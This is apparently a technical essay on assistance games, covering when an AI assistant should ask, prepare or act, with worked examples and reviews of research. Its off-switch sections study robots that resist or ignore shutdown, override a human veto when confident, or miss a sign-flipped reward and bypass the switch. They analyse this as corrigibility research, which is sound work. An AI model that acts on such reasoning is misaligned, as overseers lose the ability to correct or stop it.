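Suppose a task has n steps, and each guess is right with probability p if all the earlier ones were. After the first mistake, every later step is wrong too. The person checks the work only at the end, and the assistant then redoes everything from the first mistake onward, this time correctly. Step k needs redoing unless the first k guesses were all right, so the expected number of steps to redo is

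Σ (1 − pᵏ), summed over k from 1 to n

With ten steps and p = 0.9, this comes to 4.1 steps. If no step depended on an earlier one, the assistant would redo only one step on average. The chance of getting all ten right is 35% in both cases, but mistakes lead to much more rework when later steps depend on them.

Checking after step 5 as well would reduce the expected number of repeated steps from 4.1 to 2.6. The extra check is worthwhile if it is less of a burden on the person than redoing 1.5 steps.

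The person also has to find the mistake, which takes longer in a long task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents that booked trips, edited images and did other multistep tasks. When the result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning and inspected one step after another until they found the first error. If the error is at step m of n, the time needed to deal with it is

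m · t_inspect + t_correct + (n − m + 1) · t_redo

The later a mistake occurs in a task, the longer it takes to find but the less work it spoils. If inspecting a step takes as long as redoing it, these effects cancel out, and the total correction time depends only on the length of the task. The pie example used a fixed penalty of 1 for a correction, which would be too low for a task with dozens of steps.

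Zhou and colleagues used this model to schedule checks during a task and tested the schedule with 48 people. The schedule reduced completion time by about 14% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the participants preferred it.

Late corrections can still help if the assistant can revise its earlier work. In Gulati and colleagues' code repair tasks, models that knew every constraint from the start had a 0.81 chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, compared with 0.56 for models that were missing one and never learned it. Learning it 90% of the way through raised the chance to 0.68, about half the gain from knowing it at the start.

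A correction can also teach the assistant more when its guesses are connected. When Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant built the walls too tall, all the extra blocks came from the same wrong belief about the height, so the player had to break only one. Each extra block had lowered the shared reward by 1, and removing it restored that 1. The mistake therefore wasted only the time spent placing and removing the blocks, and the assistant did most of that work.

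## When the human is unreliable, slow or changes preference

Asking first and acting robustly first both depend on Alice's answer, and guessing depends on her correction. The earlier calculation let the robot mishear only answers, and guessing caught up with acting robustly first at an error rate of 0.1. Suppose instead that the robot can mishear corrections too, so that whenever Alice names a filling, it bakes a different one with probability e. Each wrong pie still costs 5, and then she names her filling again. The expected costs are

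Robust first: 3.5 + 5e/(1 − e)

Guess: 2 + 2/(1 − e)

The two are now equal at e = 1/7, or about 14%, where both have a loss of 4.33. When e is higher, guessing has the lower loss. Mishearing affects guessing less because Alice only has to name a filling if the first pie is wrong.

People may also reply slowly or not at all. If there is time for only one pie, Alice's answer is worth 4, and asking and waiting for it subtract 1.5. If she replies with probability a, and the robot bakes apple when she doesn't, the expected gain from asking is 4a − 1.5, which is positive only if a is above 0.375. If she always replies but needs time to decide, each extra step subtracts another 0.5, so five extra steps reduce the gain from 2.5 to zero.

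### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give a more general model of when a machine should leave a decision to a person. They were worried about machines that resist being turned off. A robot that is sure of its objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve anything once it is off.

In the game, a robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot has three choices:

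- It can act immediately, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Proposing and then obeying the reply is called deferring. The gain from deferring, Δ, is its expected value minus that of the better of the other two choices:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

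Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. A rational human allows it when U is positive and vetoes it when U is negative.

To see what this implies, let G be the part of the expected value that comes from good outcomes, E[U given U > 0] · P(U > 0). Let L be the size of the part that comes from bad ones, E[−U given U < 0] · P(U < 0). Acting immediately is worth G − L. Deferring to a rational human is worth G, because she blocks every bad outcome. If acting looks better than switching off, deferring gains G − (G − L) = L. If switching off looks better, deferring gains G. In both cases

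Δ = min(G, L)

This is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same reasoning proves that free information cannot hurt on average.

The result holds only if the veto depends on U. If lightning were equally likely to cut the robot's power whether its action was good or bad, the interruption would give it no information about U, and the robot would do better to choose for itself.

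### How much human error is too much

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. They prove that a robot certain of U should defer only if the human never makes a mistake.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through a less extreme case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob is considering booking Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60, so booking it is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes it first, there is a 0.6 chance that she approves, and the hotel's average value when she approves is 30, so proposing is worth 18.

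Now suppose Alice's reply is wrong with probability ε, whether the hotel is good or bad for her. Deferring is then worth (1 − ε)G − εL. When booking looks better than doing nothing, deferring beats it only if

ε < L/(G + L)

The table applies this formula to two beliefs that Neth discusses and one in between.

| Rob's belief about the hotel's value | Book at once | Defer, if Alice makes no errors | Deferring is better if the error rate is below |
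|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −25 to 75 | 25 | 28.1 | 10% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

In the last row, Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, and an error rate of just over 1% is enough to make him book without asking.

The two kinds of error are not equally important. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive the value of deferring for any belief and for separate error rates. If Alice vetoes a good hotel with probability ε₊ and approves a bad one with probability ε₋, deferring beats booking when

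ε₊ · G < (1 − ε₋) · L

With the belief in the last row, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5. If Alice never vetoes a good hotel, Rob should defer even if she approves 99% of the bad ones, since he would otherwise book them all. But if she vetoes 2% of the good ones, he should book without asking even if she catches every bad one.

People probably make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with the approval probability

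π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β))

where a higher β means a less reliable human. At β = 10, Alice would approve a hotel worth 30 to her with probability 0.95, but one worth 5 with probability only 0.62. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

The slope π′ measures how quickly the chance of approval rises with U, and a correction is a reply that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of corrections depending on U, and the second is the loss they would cause if they came at random. When μ is positive, the result follows from subtracting μ from both sides of E[U · π(U)] = μ · E[π(U)] + σ² · E[π′(U)], which holds when U is normally distributed.

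The formula also shows that the gain from deferring depends strongly on the robot's uncertainty, σ. If the human makes no errors and μ is 10, the gain is 4.0 when σ is 20 but only 0.04 when σ is 5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot as uncertain as possible, to make it defer more, makes it less useful. In their calculations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what its evidence justified. Strengthening its incentive to defer beyond that point reduced that value, and by a larger amount when the robot had more actions to choose from.

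Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, similarly found that a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about a person's utility. Their robot learns from the person's choices, such as which of two risottos has the better amount of butter, and these choices are close to random when the two risottos are almost equally good.

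### Listening without obeying

These results are consistent with the proof that a free answer cannot hurt. Neth explains that the proof is about learning, while a robot that defers also gives up its choice. With the belief in the last row of the table and an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing Alice's reply and then deciding is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Rob would book the hotel even if she said no.

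A robot that ignores a veto in this way acts sensibly if its prior, the belief it starts with, is right. But the off-switch game was supposed to remove the need to get the robot's beliefs about human preferences exactly right, and Neth objects that the prior matters again when the human is fallible. The objection is more serious when a mistake is permanent, as in another example Neth borrows from Russell, where a robot is confident about a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky orange forever.

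Neth adds that a robot might not value information. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free evidence because it could be misleading. An agent that isn't sure it will update its beliefs correctly can also have reason to refuse.

A perfectly rational human may also be the wrong person to decide if the robot knows something she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

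| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, and this policy is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for permission only when the code is modern, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

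The assistant would do even better if it could tell her which kind of code it had, because she could then block both mismatches. That is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But partial fixes can backfire. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, sometimes makes the best assistant defer less often.

### Repeated play and costly feedback

The off-switch game assumes that there is only one round and that replying takes the human no effort. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines what happens without these assumptions. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and a corrigible machine is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.

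In Freedman and Gleave's example of repeated play, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot chooses between action a, worth −1, and action b, worth 1, without knowing these values. It proposes a, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it should obey, but with 99 rounds left it should stay on and propose b, because shutting down would give up the value of the remaining rounds. Freedman and Gleave remove this reason to disobey by giving the human a third reply, "wait," which rejects the proposal without ending the game. The robot can then treat an order to shut down as evidence that it has nothing useful left to do.

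Human error also matters more in longer games. A plan with many steps and branches is harder to judge than a single action, so people will probably make more mistakes about it. A robot that knows this has more reason to disregard their judgment. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking only about the next small action, which people can judge more easily.

But that means asking often, and feedback takes time and effort. They describe a household robot that would be safe but almost useless because it asks whether it should shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. A question is worth asking only if the gain is larger than the loss from the time and effort. If asking Alice about the hotel lowered the payoff by 1 and she made no errors, Rob should still ask with the belief in the first row of the hotel table, where deferring gains 8, but not with the belief in the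 last row, where it gains 0.5.

Freedman and Gleave noticed that when robots in their examples failed the strict test for corrigibility, they usually paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had just rejected. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, although they had no definition of how much is enough.

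A commenter replied that human irrationality matters less than the robot having a wrong model of it. If Alice always said the opposite of what she meant and the robot knew this, her answers would be as useful as honest ones. The commenter also doubted that people can always judge small actions safely. A person approving each bit a machine sends over the internet would have no idea what the whole message does.

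Freedman agreed with both points. She thought it impossible to remove every error from a model of a person, so she preferred methods that still work when the model is wrong. She added that it isn't clear what counts as a single action. Making paperclips could be one action, but so could running a paperclip factory or bending one piece of wire.

These objections limit the off-switch result, but a robot still gains from letting a person veto its actions when it is unsure what the person wants, the person is well informed, and asking takes little time or effort. Outside those conditions, whether the robot defers depends on its beliefs, including its prior over the person's preferences.

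### The price of a wrong prior

Fern and colleagues calculated what a wrong prior costs in their model of help that people can ignore. With the right prior, the expected number of rejected offers is at most the entropy of the goals, which is 1.30 bits for Alice's fruit. If the assistant uses a prior Q when the true probabilities are P, the limit rises to

entropy of P + KL(P‖Q)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly Q fits P:

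KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(g) · log₂(P(g)/Q(g)), summed over the goals g

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

The proof needs only a small change. Each rejected offer still removes at least half of the probability on the assistant's list, but that probability now comes from Q, so there can be at most log₂(1/Q(g)) rejections if the true goal is g. Averaging this bound over the true probabilities gives the entropy plus the KL divergence.

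Suppose the robot has swapped the figures for apple and cherry. It assigns 0.1 to apple, 0.3 to blueberry and 0.6 to cherry, while the true figures are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Filling | True probability | Robot's prior | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 × log₂ 6 = 1.55 |
| Blueberry | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cherry | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 × log₂(1/6) = −0.26 |

The divergence is 1.29 bits, which raises the limit from 1.30 to 2.59 rejected offers. The actual average rises from 0.4 to 0.9 because the robot now offers Alice cherries first, and she wants something else nine times out of ten.

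In the original cost model, this mistake would do no harm. The robot would give its best guess a probability of 0.6, below the threshold of 0.7, so it would make the crust and ask, at the usual cost of 3.5. But if the robot mistakenly gave cherry a probability of 0.8, it would guess, expecting an average cost of 3.0 when the true average was 6.5. Asking protects the robot from a wrong prior only if that prior leaves it unsure enough to ask.

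When designers don't know the true probabilities, they can treat all goals as equally likely. Fern and colleagues prove that the number of rejected offers is then at most log₂ of the number of goals, in every episode as well as on average. For three fruits, the limit is 1.58 rejected offers, 0.29 more than with the true probabilities.

### Why zero is worse than a small number

If the robot gives cherry a probability of 0 and Alice sometimes wants it, the formula divides by zero and the KL divergence is infinite. The theorem then sets no limit on the number of rejected offers.

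Bayes' rule can raise a very small probability given enough evidence, but it can never raise a probability of zero, because zero times anything is zero. Suppose the robot sees several independent signs that Alice wants cherry, each four times as likely if she does as if she doesn't. Four such signs raise the probability that she wants cherry from 0.01 to 0.72, and ten raise it from one in a million to just above one half.

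Reserving a little probability for every goal on the list avoids this problem. Suppose an assistant that suggests folders spreads 5% of its probability evenly over all one million of them. If its original prior was right, the limit on expected rejections rises by at most log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.07. The assistant will make at most 24 wrong suggestions, however unlikely it thought the right folder was.

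The reserve can't cover an objective missing from the list. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that this kind of omission can lead a robot to ignore a shutdown order. In one of the paper's games, a programming error flips a sign in the robot's reward function, so the robot assigns +54 to an outcome worth −50 to the human. None of the robot's candidate objectives makes that outcome bad, so an order to shut down doesn't change its plan. Carey found that a robot hard-coded to obey the order would avoid the loss, provided it couldn't find a way to bypass the switch.

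Such a robot can even explain away evidence that it is wrong about what the user wants. In a comment on the post about fragility, Gleave describes a machine that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, it concludes that the user is embarrassed by such plain tastes. A machine that allows for human error needs some way to detect when it is attributing too much of the user's behavior to error.

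### When the objective changes

So far, θ has stayed fixed, but people change their minds. Suppose that at each step there is a 0.1 chance that Alice picks a filling again, using the same probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. She may pick the same one. If she wants something else by the time a pie is ready, she objects and the robot starts again. The expected costs change as follows:

| Strategy | Fixed preference | Preference may change |
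|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Robust first | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Guess | 4.0 | 4.6 |

Changes in Alice's preference hurt asking first most, because her answer has to stay true for four steps while the robot makes the crust and then fills and bakes the pie. If the robot makes the crust before asking, her answer has to stay true for only two steps, and the crust suits whatever she wants next.

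One might therefore expect an assistant to avoid irreversible actions when preferences change often. Mayer (2024) tested this idea in an MIT master's thesis, *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, using small assistance games with two or four nodes and a goal that could move. The robot could take irreversible actions that permanently removed some possible moves. Mayer varied how often the goal moved and how well the human acted.

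When the human acted randomly or only roughly optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions as the goal moved more often. It rarely took any when the human acted optimally.

The pie example suggests one explanation. Suppose again that there is time for only one pie, and let s be the probability that Alice doesn't pick again between answering and eating. If she does pick again, she has a 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 chance of choosing the same filling. Following her answer therefore gives the right pie with probability s + 0.46(1 − s), compared with 0.6 for baking apple without asking. Her answer is worth

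10 × (0.46 + 0.54s) − 6 = 5.4s − 1.4

If her preference never changes, the robot gains 4 by waiting for her answer, as before, minus 1.5 for the question and the delay. Holding the crust is worthwhile only if s, the probability that she doesn't pick again over two steps, is above 0.54. If she picks again with probability 0.1 at each step, s is 0.81 and the robot gains 1.5 overall by waiting. If the probability is 0.3, s is 0.49 and the robot should put in the apples at once. The robot therefore makes an irreversible choice sooner when her preference changes more often.

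Keeping options open helps only if the robot will later know when to use them. If the goal changes often, old information becomes less useful, and an unreliable human makes it hard to get new information. An optimal human's actions are a better guide to where the goal is now, so a robot that has kept its options open can follow the goal as it moves. This would explain both of Mayer's results, though other explanations are possible. For example, removing moves might also stop a careless human from wandering away from the goal.

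The explanation applies to a single, final choice. If the robot could easily swap dishes throughout the evening, more frequent changes in Alice's preferences would give it more reason to keep every dish available, as long as she kept telling it what she wanted. Games with two or four nodes are weak evidence about larger tasks, but they show that a designer can't make an assistant cautious just by having it assume that people change their minds.

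## Computing when to ask, prepare or commit

So far, we have fixed a strategy in advance and then evaluated it. A robot can instead follow a policy that chooses each action based on the current state of the kitchen, s, and the robot's current belief, b. All three strategies are special cases of such a policy. With a single policy, the robot can make a crust while Alice is out, ask her when she gets home, and start an apple filling without asking if it finds an apple corer on the counter.

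### The Bellman equation over beliefs

The standard way to find the best policy is the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation in terms of the situations that can follow it:

V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, b, a) + γ · Σ P(y given s, b, a) · V(s′, b_y) ], summed over the possible observations y

R(s, b, a) is the expected immediate reward of action a, averaged over the candidate objectives. The observation y is what the robot sees next, including any answer from Alice. The new state is s′, and b_y is again the updated belief. The robot can improve b_y by asking a question or s′ by kneading.

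In the original pie example, each step of delay already subtracts 0.5, so γ can be 1. The calculation works backward from the end. Once the crust is ready and Alice has named a filling, the pie needs two more steps, so the situation is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

Just before that, at step 3, the crust is ready and Alice has come home but hasn't said what she wants. Asking is worth 9 − 1 = 8. Filling the crust with apple is worth 9 if she wants apple and 4 if she doesn't, or 7 on average. Waiting a step and then asking is worth 7.5. The robot should therefore ask, and the situation is worth 8. Repeating this for the earlier steps gives the following values:

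| Situation | Make crust | Wait | Ask | Fill with apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0, empty counter | 6.5 | 6.5 | – | – |
| Step 1, half a crust | 7.0 | 7.0 | – | – |
| Step 2, crust ready | – | 7.5 | – | 7.0 |
| Step 3, crust ready, Alice home | – | 7.5 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

A dash marks an action that is unavailable or useless. The 6.5 at the start is the value of acting robustly first, as before. Waiting ties with making the crust because the crust takes two steps and Alice is away for three, so the robot has one step to spare. A second idle step would lower the value to 6.0, and a third to 5.5, the value of asking first. Any chance of Alice coming home early would make starting at once better than waiting.

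### Why planning depth matters

Making the crust brings no reward by itself. It is useful only because the robot will later ask a question and use the answer to fill the pie, which is ready at step 5. A planner that counted only rewards from the next three steps would value making the crust no more than standing idle.

Some planners look one question ahead. They compare asking and then baking the right pie, worth 5.5 here, with baking the most likely pie now, worth 6.0. Such a planner would choose apple and miss the plan worth 6.5. In this kitchen the mistake does no harm if the robot reconsiders after every step, because both plans start with the crust. At step 2 the planner would find that waiting to ask is better than adding the apples.

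It does do harm if the guess starts with a different step. The special apple crust from earlier makes an apple pie worth 10.5 but suits no other filling. Suppose that throwing away a finished crust subtracts 1 from the total. The planner now prefers an apple pie with the special crust, worth 6.3. When it reconsiders at step 2, it carries on, because that is worth 7.3 and waiting to ask is worth only 7.0. A planner that looked far enough ahead would have made the plain crust and earned 6.5.

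Looking further ahead takes much more computation, because the number of possible futures multiplies at every step. With six actions and four possible observations after each, looking five steps ahead produces 24⁵ branches, or about 8 million.

### Assuming that the uncertainty is about to end

One shortcut, called hindsight optimization or QMDP, is to plan as though the robot will learn the objective at the next step. The value of an action is then an average of the values it would have under each known objective:

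Q(b, a) = Σ b(θ) · Q_θ(s, a)

This shortcut correctly selects making the crust at step 0, where that is worth 8 under every objective and waiting is worth 7.5. But it fails at step 3, where it values waiting at 8.5, asking at 8 and filling with apple at 7. It assumes the robot will learn the filling without asking, so the robot waits. If Alice volunteers nothing, the robot makes the same calculation at the next step and waits again.

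Hindsight optimization works better when people reveal their goals without being asked. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) applied it to robots that assist the person steering them. The paper acknowledges that such a system "never tries to gather information," but the person provides input continuously anyway.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) tested the approach with people who used a joystick to steer a robot arm toward a bite of food. The usual design, predict-then-act, helps only once it is confident of the person's goal. In this task it took 29.4 seconds on average to become that confident, and it helped only 31% of the time. The hindsight method turned the fork the right way and moved it toward all the bites at once. Users said this early help was the most useful because it helped with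 the slowest part of the task. With the hindsight method, they finished faster and used the joystick less than with predict-then-act.

The method could help early only when the goals had something in common. When a robot hand is directly between two objects, no movement brings it closer to both, so the method gives no help until one object becomes the more likely goal. In a gift-wrapping task, people spent less time idle and collided less with the robot when it used the hindsight method, but results for total completion time were mixed. Committing to a goal also had an advantage in this task, because predict-then-act could use a more optimized motion planner once it had identified the goal.

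### How hard the exact problem is

No shortcut of this kind can be exact in every case unless some very hard problems turn out to be easy. Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward in a hidden-goal problem is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and nobody knows how to solve them in polynomial time.

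This is surprising because hidden-goal problems are a special case of POMDPs, and for general POMDPs with predictable effects the same question is only NP-complete, which computer scientists believe is easier. The difference comes from the person, whose random choices can take the place of random effects.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The assistant and the person take turns setting variables to true or false, and the person chooses by coin flip. The hidden goal is one clause of a formula, and the assistant earns 1 if that clause is true at the end. It can be sure of earning 1 only if it can make every clause true however the coins land. Deciding whether it can do this is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

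Solving the helper action model, in which people can ignore bad help, is also PSPACE-complete if the world is random. The coin flips then come from the world instead of the person. If the world is predictable and there is a fixed limit on how many actions suit each goal, finding the policy with the fewest misses in the worst case is NP-complete.

The problem becomes easy if only one action suits each goal at each point. Fern and colleagues show that the best assistant's worst-case number of misses then equals the rank of the tree of routes to the goals. An endpoint has rank 0. A fork has the rank of its highest-ranked branch, plus one if two branches tie for highest. Three successive forks leading to eight rooms give a rank of 3, so even the best assistant may open three wrong doors. A long corridor with one room off it at each point has rank 1, however many rooms there are, because the assistant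 can keep opening the way ahead and be wrong only once, when the person turns off.

In the hard cases, the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues call these cases "quite pathological" and expect people's first few actions to reveal much more in ordinary tasks. An assistant can then do well without planning to gather information. In their experiments, searching further ahead improved performance slightly but took much more computing. Their assistants couldn't ask questions, but they believed a small amount of look-ahead would be enough to handle questions, which help only once they are answered.

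### A faster exact method

The problem is harder when the person also plans around what the robot will infer. In the original reduction to a POMDP, the imagined coordinator chooses a rule for what Alice would do for each filling she might want. With four possible actions, there are 4³ = 64 such rules for three fillings and over a million for ten.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided listing these rules. A planner that works backward already has the robot's reply to each of Alice's actions. Alice knows θ, so the planner can find her best action for each θ and discard the others:

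α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α_v(s′), summed over s′

Here α_σ(s) is the value of following the conditional plan σ from s, which includes θ, and v is the part of the plan that follows Alice's action aᴴ. Malik and colleagues prove that this update still finds the best policy. To allow for human error, they replace the maximum with an average over the actions a person might take, weighted by probability.

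In a cooking game with two ingredients and three possible recipes, the new method cut the solving time from 394.5 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Adding a third ingredient made the problem much harder, but the new method solved it in five seconds, and the older one had not finished after two hours.

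In one solution, the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. The robot starts by preparing meat, which both recipes need. The person then prepares tomatoes if they want soup, but does nothing for a turn if they want a sandwich, because any ingredient they prepared would also fit the soup. The robot takes the pause to mean that they want a sandwich. It never has to ask, since it takes a robust step first and then waits to see what the person does.

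This works less well with people who don't signal. In a test with four recipes, simulated people who chose their actions to inform the robot got the right meal more than 90% of the time. Those who acted as if they were alone got it about 70% of the time if they were otherwise rational and about 40% if they also made errors.

### Planning for 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

Even the faster method can't list 10⁴⁰⁰ possible objectives. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate the quantities that the Bellman equation needs. Their Minecraft game uses an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where each location holds one of ten block types, including air. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 if it brings the house closer to the player's plan and loses 1 if it moves the house further from the plan. A guess that is right with probability p therefore has an expected immediate reward of 2p − 1, which is positive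 when p is greater than one half.

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that learns by trial and error without planning. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. They also tried rewarding it only for its own blocks and giving it extra encouragement to place correct ones. This helped a little, but they warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own work might stop the player from building.

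Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go. The network has four outputs: promising actions, the value of the current situation, the likely block type at each location, and the player's likely next action. The algorithm then uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones:

1. It picks an action for the assistant and samples a reply from the predicted player.
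2. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted house plans.
3. It updates its prediction of the house, given the simulated reply, and continues from there.
4. When it reaches a new situation, it uses the network's value estimate for the rest of the game.

The third step lets the assistant plan for what it will learn later, which a two-phase design can't do. The fourth lets a short search count the benefits of work even when they come much later. The network predicts ten probabilities at each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers in all, rather than storing a probability for every house.

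The researchers tested the assistants on 1,000 games with a simulated player and houses that had not appeared in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did equally well when, after training, its network chose actions directly without search, so the computationally intensive planning can be done in advance. A version that couldn't remember earlier moves contributed nothing, presumably because it couldn't combine evidence about the house over time.

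In tests with a more realistic simulated player, Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by imitation. The first was trained to predict what players would do next. The second had the same training, then was trained further on the actions of an expert human assistant. The first built 2.3% of the house and the second 2.9%, while AssistanceZero built 26.0%.

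In a study, 16 people each built the same house once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the better imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the imitation assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

The same trained policy produced both behaviors described at the start, digging out the foundation as safe early help and shortening the walls in response to corrections. Participants were particularly impressed that the assistant removed several wrong blocks after they had broken one or two. But it could only move, wait, and place or break blocks, so the experiment provides no evidence about when to ask. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to chatbots by treating messages as actions, and they expect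 this would give the chatbot a reason to ask clarifying questions.

### Learning a shared code over many rounds

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* provides one for a simpler game repeated for T rounds. In each round, the person has a preference and takes one action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, responds with one action, and then sees the reward.

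Alice and the robot have to develop a code. Suppose Alice can leave a red or a blue cloth on the counter, and the robot assigns one pie to each color. The robot bakes one pie per dinner, worth 10 if it is the right one and 0 if not. If red already means apple, making blue mean blueberry adds an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 per dinner, since Alice wants blueberry 30% of the time. It adds nothing if red already means blueberry. These diminishing returns let an efficient algorithm find a good code without checking every possible one.

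The pair's average reward is guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best fixed code's average. The best code for the two cloths covers apple and blueberry and averages 9 per dinner, so the pair's long-run average would be at least about 5.7. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP.

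Over T rounds, the total shortfall from this target grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a way to signal a change of code, the total grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds.

The proof relies on the person rarely changing the code and the assistant adapting quickly after each change. The assistant should therefore wait for the person's signal, act on its current interpretation and learn from the reward, even though some guesses will be wrong. The result doesn't cover preparation, because each player acts only once per round. Extending the result to long tasks with a fixed preference, such as baking one pie over several steps, is still an open problem.

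### When one action reveals the objective

The assumption that uncertainty is about to end is correct in some games. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, for example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from four blocks. The person places the first block, which reveals nothing about the shape. The robot puts a block on top of it, which suits both shapes. The remaining two blocks both go at the side for the squat shape, while for the tall shape one goes on top and one at the side.

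A robot that assumes the person acts as if alone expects someone who wants the squat shape to place the next block at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape to be equally likely to place it at the side or on top. If the robot's initial probability for the squat shape is b, seeing a block placed at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). At b = 0.2, this is one third, so the robot puts the last block on top and builds the tall shape. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot completes the tall shape by adding one at the side. Whenever b is below one third, nothing the person does will produce the squat shape.

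A robot that expects the person to signal can do better. Someone who wants the tall shape loses nothing by putting their block on top, so a block at the side clearly signals the squat shape. The paper proves that this reasoning is optimal whenever every goal has its own signal and signaling doesn't hurt performance on the task. Its algorithm checks these conditions and finds the signals in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player.

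In such a game, the robot should take any steps the possible goals share, wait for the person's signal, and then commit without asking. Alice could signal by taking a fruit out of the fridge, but she can't do that while she is at the office. The paper leaves open what to do when one action is the best signal for several goals.

The robot also has to be right that the person is signaling. If people in the block game act as if alone and b is 0.2, those who want the tall shape will place their block at the side half the time, and the robot will then build the wrong shape. It will be wrong in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of games, compared with 20% for a robot that always builds the tall shape. The paper acknowledges that earlier research raised this kind of concern, but argues that people have more control over the result when the robot responds more strongly to their actions. When the robot can't tell whether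 Alice is signaling, a question may be worth asking.

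## Tests with people and language models

*Act or Clarify?*, which introduced the regret-based model of human questions mentioned earlier, had people choose between asking a question, giving an answer that suits every goal, and giving an answer that suits only one goal the other person might have. In the first experiment, 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks are available. They could ask what kind of drink the customer wanted, list every drink, or list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks.

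The researchers varied how predictable customers were and how long the menu was. Customers were either equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink, or almost certain to want one of them. The bar had either two or four drinks of each kind.

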